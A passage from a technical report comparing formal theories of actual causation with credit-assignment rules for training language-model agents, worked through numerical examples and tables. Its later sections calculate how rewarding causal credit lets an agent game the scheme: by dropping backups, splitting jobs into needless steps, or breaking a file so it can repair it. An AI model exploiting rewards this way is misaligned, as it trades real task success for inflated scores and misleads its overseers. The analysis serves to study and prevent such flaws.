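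The outcome could likewise be recorded in a log of the two queries as "correct, from the index", and A would then pass even the but-for test. But the reward is for a correct answer from any source. According to Lee and Bareinboim, the question determines how finely to divide the outcomes, and when the question is why the answer was correct, correct answers from different sources count as the same outcome. It is safer to record the intermediate steps: which results arrived and in what order, which ones the agent used or discarded, and what would have triggered a backup.

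In conventional software, we can tell which of two results was used, because some line of the program returns one and drops the other. This is harder to determine for a language model that has both results in its context, because saying it "used" one of them is already a causal claim, and the source it cites may not be the one that shaped its answer.

### Choosing the variables

In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, Halpern takes five examples from other authors in which the 2005 definition seems to give the wrong verdict, and attributes the problem to the model each time. One concerns a lamp with three switches, each of which can be at −1, 0 or 1. The lamp lights if at least two switches are in the same position. One switch is at 1 and the other two are at −1, so the switch at 1 seems irrelevant, but the definition makes it a cause of the lamp lighting. Halpern then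 describes a second lamp, which lights if at least one of the three positions has no switch in it. Its equation is the same, but here the switch at 1 does seem to matter, because it helps to leave position 0 empty. Adding variables such as "two switches are at −1" for the first lamp, or "no switch is at 0" for the second, gives the expected verdict on each.

A modeller who can add variables freely can also get any verdict. Halpern shows this by giving Billy's throw a second, invented route to shattering the bottle, and calls the move cheating. The proposed safeguard requires a larger model to agree with the smaller one about the old variables, however one sets them. Halpern proved that, even with this safeguard, the 2005 definition's verdict on a single event can alternate between "cause" and "not a cause" forever as the modeller adds permitted variables. Lee and Bareinboim prove that in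 this construction their own verdict settles on "not a cause" after two additions, but they leave open whether their verdicts hold under every permitted extension.

Hall thought it "plainly silly" that redescribing a situation could create a cause. In Halpern's version of the dispute, pollsters ask about the politics of two voters, Betty and Edward. If a different pollster asks about each voter, the report on Edward has no effect on the record for Betty. But if the office learns only Edward's preference and that the two agree, the report on Edward helps produce Betty's record. Halpern concludes that the two models describe different stories and that each verdict is right for its own story.

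This is a good answer when somebody knows which story is true. It is less helpful for automatic training, and Halpern admits that it is unclear how to automate the analysis without a principled way to add variables. A partial remedy is to take the variables from the system under study, as a study of software errors that Halpern cites did with a program specification. The designer of a training scheme could take them from the actual flow of data between tools, and choose them before seeing which steps would be rewarded as a result.

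### Normality

Some judgements about causes depend on what people expect, which the equations leave out. Halpern accounts for these expectations by ranking possible worlds by normality and requiring a witness to be at least as normal as the actual run. Under this rule, the bodyguard's antidote does not count as a cause of survival, because the witness needs an assassin who poisons the coffee, which is abnormal. Halpern asks whether people would judge differently in a world where poisoning was common. The same question applies to an agent's unused error handler, which seems unnecessary if the tool almost never fails but prudent if the tool fails one time in three.

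A ranking can also stop verdicts from switching back and forth endlessly as variables are added to a model. Halpern proved that adding variables cannot turn a single event from a non-cause into a cause, provided that it is abnormal for those variables to depart from their equations. He calls this assumption strong.

This approach can fail to count habitual good actions as causes. Rosenberg and Glymour discuss a gardener who waters her plants as usual. A world in which she neglects them is less normal than the actual one, so it cannot be a witness, and her watering is not a cause of the plants' survival. Similarly, a coding agent that always ran its tests before submitting would lose credit for running them. In response, Halpern grades causes by how normal their most normal witness is. A gardener neglecting her plants is more normal than the sun not shining, so her watering becomes the best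 cause of their survival.

Rosenberg and Glymour test Halpern's successive definitions on a series of examples. The last version counts the interventions needed to reach a witness, so holding a variable at its actual value counts against the witness, even though the 2015 definition relies on doing that. They find that every version fails on the Suzy and Billy example, which the plain definition handles, and conclude that the corrections are ad hoc. Training could replace human judgements of normality with the frequency of each action under the current policy. But this would make the gardener's problem worse as the agent improved, because omitting a useful step would become more abnormal the more reliably the agent took it.

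### Causes that lower the chance of success

Tools fail at random and language models usually sample their words, so a usable definition has to allow for chance. The obvious adjustment is to call a step a cause if it made the result more probable, but Fenton-Glynn (2016), in *A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition*, shows that this test misses some causes and accepts some steps that are not causes. In an example from the paper, two crime bosses, Corleone and Barzini, each order a gunman to kill a police chief. Corleone's man, Sonny, gets the first opportunity. He shoots with probability 0.9 and, if he shoots, kills with probability 0.5. If he shoots and misses, the chief escapes. Barzini's man, Turk, gets an opportunity only if Sonny does not shoot. Turk then shoots with probability 0.9 and, if he shoots, kills with probability 0.9. In the actual case, Sonny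 shoots and kills the chief.

| Orders given | Probability that the chief dies |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.531 |
| Barzini's only | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| Corleone's only | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |

Corleone's order caused the death, although it lowered the probability of death from 0.81 to 0.531. Barzini's order raised the probability of death from 0.45 to 0.531 but did not cause it.

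Fenton-Glynn keeps the idea of a contingency and asks whether the event raises the probability of the effect under it. If we hold fixed that Turk does not shoot, Corleone's order raises the probability of death from about 0 to 0.45. The probability must also stay higher when events between the order and the death return to their actual values, and it does, because it is 0.5 when Sonny shoots. If Sonny is prevented from shooting, Barzini's order raises the probability from about 0 to 0.81, but that increase disappears when Turk, as actually happened, does not shoot.

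Other definitions handle chance differently. *Towards a General Framework for Actual Causation Using CP-logic* (2014) says that an effect depends on an event if, without the event, there would have been any chance of the effect not occurring, even one in a thousand. Halpern splits a random model into deterministic ones, applies the ordinary definition to each, and reports the probability that the event was a cause. Rosenberg and Glymour object that this does not help with the gang whose leader orders his men to shoot with him. If a henchman obeys with probability p, the probability that his shot is a cause is zero for any value of p.

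Corleone's order also shows that finding the actual cause may not be what training needs. Once Barzini had given his order, Corleone's order made the chief's death less likely, so anyone who wanted the chief dead should have kept Corleone from giving it. A scheme that rewarded actual causes would reinforce Corleone's order every time Sonny happened to hit.

### The cost of checking

Like the Halpern-Pearl definitions, the productive one requires a search for a suitable W. Lee and Bareinboim prove that checking their definition is tractable for sparse, shallow models. Let n be the number of variables, d the most values a variable can take, k the most variables that feed directly into any one variable, and L the length of the longest path. For fixed k and L, the running time is at most proportional to n² times a power of d whose exponent is of order kᴸ. This exponent grows quickly, since kᴸ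 is already 243 when k = 3 and L = 5.

They also timed their program on random models with yes-or-no variables, using 50 random seeds per setting and a limit of ten seconds. With k at most 3, it took a median of less than a second on models of 20 variables, the largest they tried. Their programs for the 2015 Halpern-Pearl, Beckers-Vennekens and CNESS definitions exceeded the limit on models with more than about 12 variables. The speed advantage shrank as k grew. The Halpern-Pearl program was slower partly because it had the harder task of searching for joint causes, which the productive definition does not yet cover.

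Language-model agents have dense, deep causal graphs because an agent normally reads all the earlier turns before producing the next. Zhang reports an average of 64 turns per run for one setup on SWE-bench. In a run of that length, 63 turns feed directly into the last, and the longest path passes through every turn. There are also no equations for working out what a different step would have led to, so finding out requires running the agent again from that point. Because the agent samples its words, each new run shows only one of the possible outcomes.

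## What the common credit rules measure

Searching for actual causes takes a lot of computation, so most training methods instead score each step with a formula that needs only the returns of ordinary runs, an estimate of expected returns, or a limited number of reruns. Pignatelli and colleagues write these formulas in one general form, a function that takes a context, an action and a goal and gives a number for the action's influence. They list nine in common use but do not say which one measures credit.

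We can check this on one case, the two-query run. The formulas need probabilities, so suppose that the agent decides about B, then A, then N, and takes each step with probability 0.5 whatever it did before. The state records the steps taken so far. A correct answer comes after the note and earns a reward of 1. The agent fails only if it sends neither query, so its chance of success at the start is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

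### The return and the advantage

A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy's parameters, written θ, to raise the expected return. The expression ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which θ must move to make the chosen action aₜ more likely in state sₜ. The method multiplies this direction by the step's credit and adds up the results over the run:

change in θ ∝ Σₜ creditₜ × ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Positive credit makes a step more likely next time, and negative credit makes it less likely.

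In REINFORCE, the basic method of this family, the credit is the sum of all rewards from the step onwards:

creditₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + rₜ₊₂ + …

The only reward in the run comes at the end, so B, A and N each get 1. A discount factor does not help. *Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, 2023) points out that discounting amounts to crediting actions by how close they came to the reward in time. With γ = 0.9, N gets 0.9, A gets 0.81 and B gets 0.73, so the useless note gets the most credit because it came last.

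The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), compares an action with what the policy would have achieved on average. Before the agent decides about B, V is 0.75. Sending B makes success certain, so B's advantage is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. V is 1 from then on, so A and N each have an advantage of 1 − 1 = 0.

The advantage thus credits B, the preempted query, and gives nothing to A, the query that supplied the answer. This happens because the agent had not yet decided about A when it sent B, so sending B removed the risk that it would send neither. If the agent had sent A first, A would have received the 0.25 and B nothing. B's advantage also depends on the policy. If the agent sent A nine times in ten, its chance of success at the start would be 0.95 and B's advantage would fall to 0.05, even though the events of the run would be identical.

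Q is rarely known in practice, so methods often use the observed return minus an estimate of V(sₜ), which gives the same three numbers here. Methods that need less computation subtract the average return over many runs from the observed return and give every step the result, so B, A and N all get 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. Researchers call the subtracted amount a baseline. It is a number, unlike a baseline policy, which is a way of choosing actions.

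### Credit in hindsight

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, start from the outcome and look back. Let h(a | s, z) be the probability that the agent chose action a in state s, given that the run went on to earn the return z. Their return-based rule is:

credit = (1 − π(a | s) / h(a | s, z)) × z

Three quarters of all runs succeed, and two thirds of the successful ones include B. So h is 2/3, π is 1/2, and B's credit is 1 − π/h = 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. Once the agent has sent B, knowing that the run succeeded doesn't change the probability that it also sent A, so h equals π and A gets 0. The same goes for N.

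These numbers match the advantage, but this depends on the assumption that every action could have led to every return. That assumption fails in a run without B, because the agent cannot succeed if it also leaves out A. The advantage of leaving out A is then −0.5, but the hindsight rule gives 0 because it multiplies by a return of 0. Meulemans and colleagues report that the return-based rule is biased in many relevant environments.

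The other version conditions on a later state instead of the return. It weights each later reward by the ratio h/π, which is 1 for an irrelevant action. Meulemans and colleagues found that this version has a serious weakness when every sequence of actions leads to a different state, because the final state then reveals everything the agent did. In that case h is 1 for each action in the run, every ratio is 1/0.5 = 2, and a simplified form of the rule becomes identical to REINFORCE. In the two-query run, different actions do lead to different states, because the file holding the note exists only if the agent wrote it. Writing the note contributed to reaching a state that contains the note, so it gets the full credit of 1. A language model whose state is the whole text so far would have the same problem at every step.

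Their remedy, Counterfactual Contribution Analysis (COCOA), conditions on the reward, or on a description of what produced it, and leaves out other details of the state. Its contribution coefficient for an action a and a later reward r is:

w(s, a, r) = P(a | s, r) / π(a | s) − 1

For B this is (2/3)/(1/2) − 1 = 1/3, and for A and N it is 0. The coefficient multiplies only rewards that the agent receives, so averaging over all runs gives 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.25, the advantage again. COCOA also updates actions that the agent did not take: leaving out B has a coefficient of −1/3. (A reward that arrives in the same step as an action goes to that action in full, so N's 0 relies on the answer coming after the note.)

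COCOA is based on whether the agent would still have reached the reward after a different action. In this run, the answer is yes for all three steps. B still gets 1/3 because the coefficient averages over whether the agent goes on to send A and does not account for the agent having sent it in this run.

### Removing a step

Several rules do keep the rest of the run in place. Difference rewards come from multi-agent learning, where many agents share one result and each needs its own signal. Each agent i receives the shared result minus what the result would have been if i had done some default action:

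Dᵢ = Y − Y(i does the default, others unchanged)

We can treat B, A and N as three agents whose default is to do nothing. If either A or B does nothing, the other still produces the answer. All three get a credit of 1 − 1 = 0.

COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, replaces the fixed default with an average over what agent i might have done under its own policy:

creditᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σₓ πᵢ(x) Q(s, a with i's action changed to x)

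Here a stands for everyone's actions together. With A held fixed, the sum for B is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, so B gets 0. A and N also get 0. The advantage gave B 0.25, but COMA gives it 0 because COMA treats A as already chosen.

Ablation computes Y minus the result without the step. Li and colleagues define a more general quantity, functional dependence. It is the result when certain other variables have chosen values, minus the result when the step changes as well:

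c = Y(others set to z) − Y(others set to z, step changed to x′)

With no other variables set, c is the ablation formula. It gives all three steps 0 because each one fails the but-for test.

A step's credit depends on how "without the step" is implemented. The zeros come from letting the agent carry on after the removal, so that it falls back on the archive. If someone instead deletes the index's reply from the record but leaves the later decision to discard the archive's reply unchanged, the answer has no source. This ablation gives A a credit of 1 and gives B and N 0, because it holds UB at 0, as the witness in the modified Halpern-Pearl definition does.

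### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint project among the people who took part. Let f(Z) be the result when only the steps in the set Z take place, and T the number of steps. The share of step i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |Z|! (T − |Z| − 1)! / T! ] × [ f(Z with i) − f(Z) ]

The sum runs over every set Z of the other steps. An equivalent calculation adds the steps one at a time in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. Whichever of the two queries, A or B, comes first raises the result from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each query comes before the other in three of the six possible orders of A, B and N, so A and B get 0.5 each, while N gets 0.

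This calculation leaves out a missing step without replacing it. Li and colleagues propose a counterfactual version that replaces the step with a choice by a baseline policy, which could be a random policy, a fixed earlier policy, or the current policy. They use the current policy in training. To evaluate a set of steps, their procedure replays the run and draws new choices for those steps. It keeps the other steps as recorded until the state differs from the recorded one, and then the current policy chooses the remaining steps. The set's contribution is the actual return minus the average return of the replays.

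Replacing A, N or both never changes the result, because B is still there. Replacing B produces B again half the time, in which case the run continues as before. Otherwise the agent has no archive query, decides again about A, and succeeds half the time. The average return is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, a loss of 0.25. Replacing A along with B doesn't lower the average return further, since the procedure would have redrawn A anyway. B therefore gets 0.25 in every order, and A and N get 0.

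If the baseline policy never sends a query or writes a note, the same procedure gives B 0.75 and A 0.25. The split is no longer even because removing B leads the agent to reconsider A, while removing A comes too late to affect B. B gets more credit because it comes earlier in the run, regardless of which query's result the agent used.

| Rule | B, preempted | A, used | N, note |
|---|---|---|---|
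| Return shared by all steps | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Advantage | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Hindsight, given the return | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Hindsight, given a final state that records every step | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| COCOA coefficient, given the reward | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| COMA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ablation, with the rest of the run free to respond | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value, missing steps absent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
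| Counterfactual Shapley value, current policy as baseline | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Modified Halpern-Pearl definition (1 = cause) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Shapley values must add up to the actual result minus the result with every step replaced. Here, that gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 − 0 with absent steps and 0.25 = 1 − 0.75 with the current policy. The advantages must also add up to 1 − 0.75, because the tools in this example never fail and the agent's choices are the only source of chance.

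Only the Halpern-Pearl definition picks out A alone.

### Preemption and redundancy look the same from outside

In the variant where the agent reads both results, A and B are redundant and neither preempts the other. The Shapley calculation needs only the value of f for each set of steps, and N can be left out because it never matters:

| Steps that take place | Y if the agent uses the first result | Y if the agent reads both |
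|---|---|---|
| Neither query | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns are identical, so the Shapley values are too. Changing the weights in the formula could not make them differ, because any method whose only input is this table must give the preempted query the same credit as a redundant one.

The same is true of the other training rules. The advantage also depends on the order and probabilities of the decisions, but these are the same in both variants. The variants differ in UA and UB, which record whose result the agent used, and none of the formulas contains these variables. The Halpern-Pearl definition distinguishes the variants because it can hold UB at its actual value, which was 0 in the original run and 1 when the agent read both results.

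*On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* defines both patterns using structural equations and leaves the theory of causation as a parameter. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) targets the same two patterns in its synthetic tests.

### What counts as a non-cause

Li and colleagues require a credit rule to satisfy "causal admissibility", which means that actions that are not causes get zero credit. This requirement does not necessarily exclude B, because under their Appendix C an action is a non-cause only if the functional dependence c is zero in every context, that is, for every setting of the other steps and every outcome of chance.

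N meets this standard because the answer never depends on the note. B does not meet it, because when A is set to 0, the answer is correct if the agent sends B and wrong otherwise, so c = 1. Admissibility therefore places no limit on the credit a rule can give B. It rules out credit for steps that could never have mattered, such as the note, but not for preempted steps such as B, which could have mattered but did not.

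A companion condition, "causal power", requires non-zero credit for actions that cause the reward. The formal version again covers any action that the result depends on in some context, so A is included. Li and colleagues prove that their values meet both conditions, but A's value in the two-query run is 0 when the current policy is the baseline, so causal power can hold for A only across runs. In a run without B, A's value is 0.375.

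Even N's zero credit depends on when the note is written. Suppose the agent writes it before deciding about either query, and the note is part of the state. If the new choice about the note differs from the old one, the state changes, the procedure draws both queries again, and the average return falls to 0.75. The calculation over all the sets then gives the note 0.0625 and B 0.1875.

This result follows from Li and colleagues' assumption that the random draws behind an action in one state are independent of those in any other state. Under that assumption, a note influences which queries the agent later sends, even though it doesn't change the probability of each, so it no longer counts as a non-cause. Notes in failed runs get negative credit in the same way, and the positive and negative credit balance on average. But in a single run, a rule that has been proved admissible can still give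 positive credit to a useless note.

### Why exploration removes hidden confounding

When an agent learns from its own exploration, a hidden factor mostly cannot lead training to treat a correlation between notes and success as an effect of the notes. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) explains why with an example from sport.

A player shoots only when healthy and close to the goal. A shot scores if the player is healthy and close and the goalkeeper is unhealthy. Each of these conditions holds half the time. A coach who does not know the player's health sees that half of the shots from close range go in. But if the coach ordered a shot from close range, it would score only a quarter of the time, because the player would be unhealthy half the time. The player's health is a confounder because it affects both the action and the reward and is missing from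 the coach's data. The player knows when he is healthy, so he finds that his shots in that condition score half the time, whether he observes them or decides to take one.

An agent that learns from its own runs is in the player's position. Its choice about the note depends on the text it has read and on random draws made by the training program. The draws affect the result only through that choice, and the learner has access to the text. If runs that share the same text succeed more often with a note than without one, the note must be responsible for the difference, unless the difference is due to chance in a limited sample.

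Schulte and Poupart state the condition as observation-equivalence, meaning that the policy being trained has the same observations as the policy that acted. Learning from other people's records can also satisfy it. The Go masters whose games helped train AlphaGo could see only the board, and so could AlphaGo. The condition fails if experienced staff write notes only on questions they recognise as easy, and a model trains on their transcripts without knowing which questions those were. It also fails in Zhang's coin example, where the action depends on a coin that the log leaves out. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise separates online learning from learning on observational data, which may have unobserved confounders.

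The argument covers questions such as "What if I had taken a shot instead of passing?" but not the same question asked once the player knows that the pass led to nothing. Schulte and Poupart call this a hindsight query, and answering it requires a causal model even when the agent learns online.

### The average push on a useless note

Without confounding, the plain policy gradient treats a coincidental step fairly on average, even though REINFORCE gives it full credit in every success. Let p be the probability of writing the note in a given state, and let θ be the parameter that controls it through the usual logistic formula, p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). Then ∇log π is 1 − p when the agent writes the note and −p when it doesn't. If the note has no effect on anything later, the average return is the same number R either way, and the average push on θ is:

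p × (1 − p) × R + (1 − p) × (−p) × R = 0

An agent that writes the note in nine runs out of ten gets a small push of 0.1R towards it in each of those runs and a large push of 0.9R away from it in the tenth. The general result uses the fact that the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0. Li and colleagues call it the score function identity, and it works for any number of actions and any set of parameters:

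Σₐ π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s) = ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0

The identity also explains why subtracting a baseline is safe. A baseline that does not depend on the action changes the credit for every action by the same amount, so its average effect on the update is zero. *Zero Collapse* (2026) makes this point about REINFORCE and adds that a baseline can make individual updates less variable.

### How a useless habit can still form

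Training uses a finite number of runs, and with raw returns the early ones can have lasting effects. Suppose every run succeeds with or without a note, p starts at 0.5, and each update adds the full push to θ. If the agent writes a note in each of the first three runs, p rises to 0.62, then 0.71, then 0.76. Each note makes the next more likely, so the probability of three in a row is 0.5 × 0.62 × 0.71 = 0.22, compared with 0.125 if p stayed at 0.5. Three runs in a row without a note are just as probable, and they lower p to 0.24. The average push is zero throughout, but p can still end up far from 0.5 for a particular agent.

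The habit also becomes hard to test as p approaches 1. At p = 0.99, about one run in a hundred has no note. That run pushes strongly against the habit and keeps the long-run average at zero, but training may stop before enough such runs occur. A real system would drift more slowly because its updates would be much smaller than in this example, but it would also make many more updates. Li and colleagues mention this kind of random drift under REINFORCE in a simulated task where only the first of a hundred actions matters.

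*Beyond variance reduction* (2020) calls the underlying pattern committal behaviour. When the baseline is low, most sampled actions have a return above it, so the update makes them more likely and the agent samples them again. With a higher baseline, the agent is more likely to try other actions. The paper shows that the natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each update, can settle permanently on an inferior action even with the baseline that makes the updates least variable. With the value function as the baseline, the policies tested in the paper reached the best action, though sometimes slowly.

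*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that a value baseline can ensure that a method of this kind converges to the best policy. It cites earlier evidence that baselines may help more by reducing committal behaviour than by reducing variance. These results concern actions that earn different rewards. A useless note is in one respect worse, because writing it never loses the agent any reward, so no loss discourages the agent from writing it again.

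In the two-query setting with p = 0.5, the average squared push on the note is 0.1875 under raw returns. Subtracting a baseline equal to the overall average return, 0.75, reduces it to 0.047, a quarter as much. Subtracting a better baseline, V(sₜ), reduces it to exactly 0, because by the time the agent decides about the note, its queries have already determined whether the answer will be correct. Real value estimates are never this accurate, least of all on long tasks where the same situation rarely recurs.

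### Two different questions

The advantage gives B 0.25 and A nothing, while the Halpern-Pearl definition gives credit to A and none to B. Both are right, because they measure different things. The Halpern-Pearl definition identifies which step caused this particular success, which was A. The advantage shows which action the agent should take more often in a given state. At the start of the run, sending B would raise the chance of success from 0.75 to 1, so the agent should send it more often. Once it has sent B, sending A makes no difference to the answer.

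Pignatelli and colleagues make a similar distinction using an environment in which the first action alone determines the return. Every later action is optimal because no alternative would do better, but none of these later actions contributes to the return. An agent can therefore behave optimally without having solved the credit assignment problem. They conclude that credit contains more information than optimal behaviour requires, including how necessary each action was.

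A policy gradient needs only the answer to the question about future behaviour, and using the causal verdict instead can do harm. Suppose the credit in the update is 1 for an actual cause and 0 otherwise. After B, an agent that also sends A gets credit for A, because the index replies first. An agent that stops at B gets no credit for stopping, although it answers just as well. The updates therefore make the agent more likely to send a second query that never improves the answer. Shapley values with absent steps have the same effect at half the strength, since A gets 0.5. Corleone's order was a more extreme case, in which the actual cause made the result less likely. Using such credit as a reward for the system to maximise raises further problems.

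For other purposes, the causal question is the right one. If the answer in the two-query run turns out to be out of date, whoever maintains the agent needs to know that the answer came from the index. If they relied on the advantages, which are 0.25 for B and 0 for A, they would check the archive instead.

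## Incentives when credit is paid as reward

A training scheme can use a step's credit as an estimate or as a reward. When the credit cₜ of step t is an estimate, it helps to work out how the policy should change, while the aim remains the expected outcome, E[Y]. When the credit is a reward, it becomes part of the aim:

aim = E[Y + w × Σₜ cₜ]

The weight w sets how much a unit of credit counts beside a success.

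When credit is used only as an estimate to help raise the success rate, a random error in it slows learning, and a systematic error can push the policy the wrong way. For example, credit for actual causes taught the agent to send a needless second query. A better estimate would correct this, because the scheme still aims for the highest success rate. When credit is paid as reward, it becomes part of the aim, so a policy that succeeds less often can be the best one under the scheme, and more data and a stronger learner only bring the agent closer to that policy.

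*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) makes a similar distinction. The survey uses "reward shaping" only for adding a bonus to the task reward, and it separately classifies methods that change the gradient estimate but not the reward. The standard safety proofs apply directly only to added bonuses.

Some bonuses that look like new rewards only rescale an existing estimate. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) considers adding each step's advantage, times a weight α, to the outcome signal. If the advantage is computed for the policy being trained, the credit for a step is Q + αA = (1 + α)Q − αV(s). The last term is a baseline, which doesn't change the expected update, and the factor 1 + α changes only the update's size. As Setlur and colleagues point out, the bonus therefore adds nothing to outcome reward.

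### The circling bicycle and the shaping theorem

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

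Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with an agent that moves along a row of positions. Each move earns −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. If every move towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward and a step back together earn (−1 + 3) + (−1) = 1. Without discounting, an agent that goes back and forth for long enough earns more than one that reaches the goal.

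The cure is to charge for a step back what the scheme pays for a step forward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the general form. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this bonus to every move from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run of three steps, the discounted bonuses add up to:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

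Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Over T steps the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If every final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent has not yet acted at s₀, so this amount is the same for every policy and does not change their ranking. In a task with no end, γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows, as long as γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded.

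The same argument works from any state and gives Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s), where Q′ includes the bonuses. The agent's preferences among actions therefore stay the same, and Klassen adds that near-optimal policies remain near-optimal. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row, the agent gains 3 for a step forward and loses 3 for a step back, so it loses 2 overall on a loop, as it did without bonuses.

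Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If the designer knows nothing about how the environment behaves, only potential differences are sure to preserve the best policy when added as bonuses on moves. Other bonuses may still be safe in a particular environment, as Bahrpeyma stresses. According to the survey, Wiewiora showed in 2003 that these potential-based bonuses have the same effect in simple Q-learning, which keeps a table of values, as starting the table at Φ instead of zero. A potential is then a first guess about the value of each state, which the agent can revise with experience.

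### Dropping a backup

The calculations in this subsection and the next two are original to this report. In each case, the agent earns more reward by succeeding less often, even though the scheme applies its credit rule without error.

Suppose an agent is rewarded with ablation credit and can ask one source or two. Each source works independently with probability 0.9, and either is enough for a correct answer. Asking both succeeds with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99, but each step then earns 1 only if its source works and the other fails, which has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The expected total credit is therefore 0.18. If the agent asks only one source, that step earns 1 whenever the source works, so the expected total is 0.9.

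- Two sources: 0.99 + 0.18w
- One source: 0.9 + 0.9w

Asking one source earns more when 0.72w > 0.09, or w > 1/8. The agent then drops the backup, and its failure rate rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10.

For sources that work with probability p, where p is above one half, the threshold is (1 − p)/(2p − 1). At p = 0.99 it is about 0.01, so when the sources are very reliable, even a small bonus makes the agent's expected reward lower with the backup than without it.

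The same credits are harmless when used as estimates. If the agent always asks source A, the expected credit of source B is 0.09, which equals the amount B adds to the success rate. An update that multiplies the gradient of the log-probability of asking B by B's own credit therefore makes asking B more likely. The credits cause harm when they are summed into a reward, because asking B also lowers A's credit from 0.9 to 0.09.

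Many methods evaluate an action using only the rewards from that step onwards. If the scheme gives each credit at its own step, the credit that the first source loses doesn't affect how the choice about the second source is evaluated. But the second source's credit still affects how the choice about the first is evaluated, so the agent learns to skip the first source and rely on the second.

### Splitting a step

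Now suppose that the scheme pays 0.1 for every step that caused a success. The agent can do a job in one step or cut it into several, each of which works with probability 0.99, and all of them must work. Every step in a successful run is then a but-for cause. With n steps, the agent expects to earn:

0.99ⁿ × (1 + 0.1n)

With one step, the agent's expected reward is 0.99 × 1.1 = 1.09. With ten steps, it is 0.904 × 2 = 1.81, although the success rate falls from 99 to 90 per cent. The expected reward keeps rising until about 90 steps, where it is about 4.05 and the agent succeeds only 40 per cent of the time.

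*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer runs or delay their end. A milestone bonus that the agent can collect only once does not accumulate in this way, but the paper notes that it can still change which runs the agent prefers.

### Creating an obstacle

The agent that breaks a file and then repairs it can exploit the same reward. Suppose that one edit is enough to pass the tests and works with probability 0.99. The agent's expected reward is 1.09, as before. If the agent first breaks another file that the tests need, it must also repair that file, and the repair works with probability 0.99. The success rate falls to 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98, but a successful run now contains two causes, the edit and the repair, so the expected reward rises to 0.98 × 1.2 ≈ 1.18.

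The agent gets no reward for the breakage itself, since under the Halpern-Pearl definition it is not a cause of success. But the breakage creates the need for a later step that is a cause, and the agent gets reward for that step. Penalizing the agent for causes of failure would not stop this in successful runs, because they contain no failure.

### What an exact theory of causation would change

The table gives the expected total credit per run under four rules. In the Halpern-Pearl column, every cause or part of a joint cause gets a credit of 1. The responsibility column uses Chockler and Halpern's formula.

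| Behaviour | Success rate | Ablation | Halpern-Pearl | Responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Two sources, first result used | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Two sources, both results read | 0.99 | 0.18 | 1.80 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| One step | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ten steps in a chain | 0.90 | 9.04 | 9.04 | 9.04 | 0.90 |
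| One step and a self-made obstacle | 0.98 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 0.98 |

If credit followed an exact theory of actual causation, coincidental and preempted steps would earn no reward. Keeping a backup source also would not reduce the agent's credit when it uses only the first result, because whichever source supplies the answer earns the full credit.

When the agent reads both results, the outcome depends on how the scheme rewards the parts of a joint cause. Giving each part full credit reverses the distortion. Two sources earn a total of 1.8 and ten would earn 9, so the agent gains by asking more sources long after their answers stop being useful. Dividing the credit among the parts, as the degree of responsibility does, removes this incentive.

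The causal judgements are already right, since each of the ten steps did cause the success, and so did the repair. The incentives to split steps and create obstacles come from rewarding the number of causes, so no refinement of the theory would remove them.

### Fixed totals

Only the Shapley column follows the success rate in every row, because Shapley values divide up a total that the outcome sets. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this property to train language models on a reward model's score for a complete response. It splits the response into words, phrases or sentences and estimates each part's Shapley value by scoring versions with other parts blanked out. The language model receives each part's value when it finishes that part. The values add up to the original score, and Cao and colleagues prove that the best policy is unchanged.

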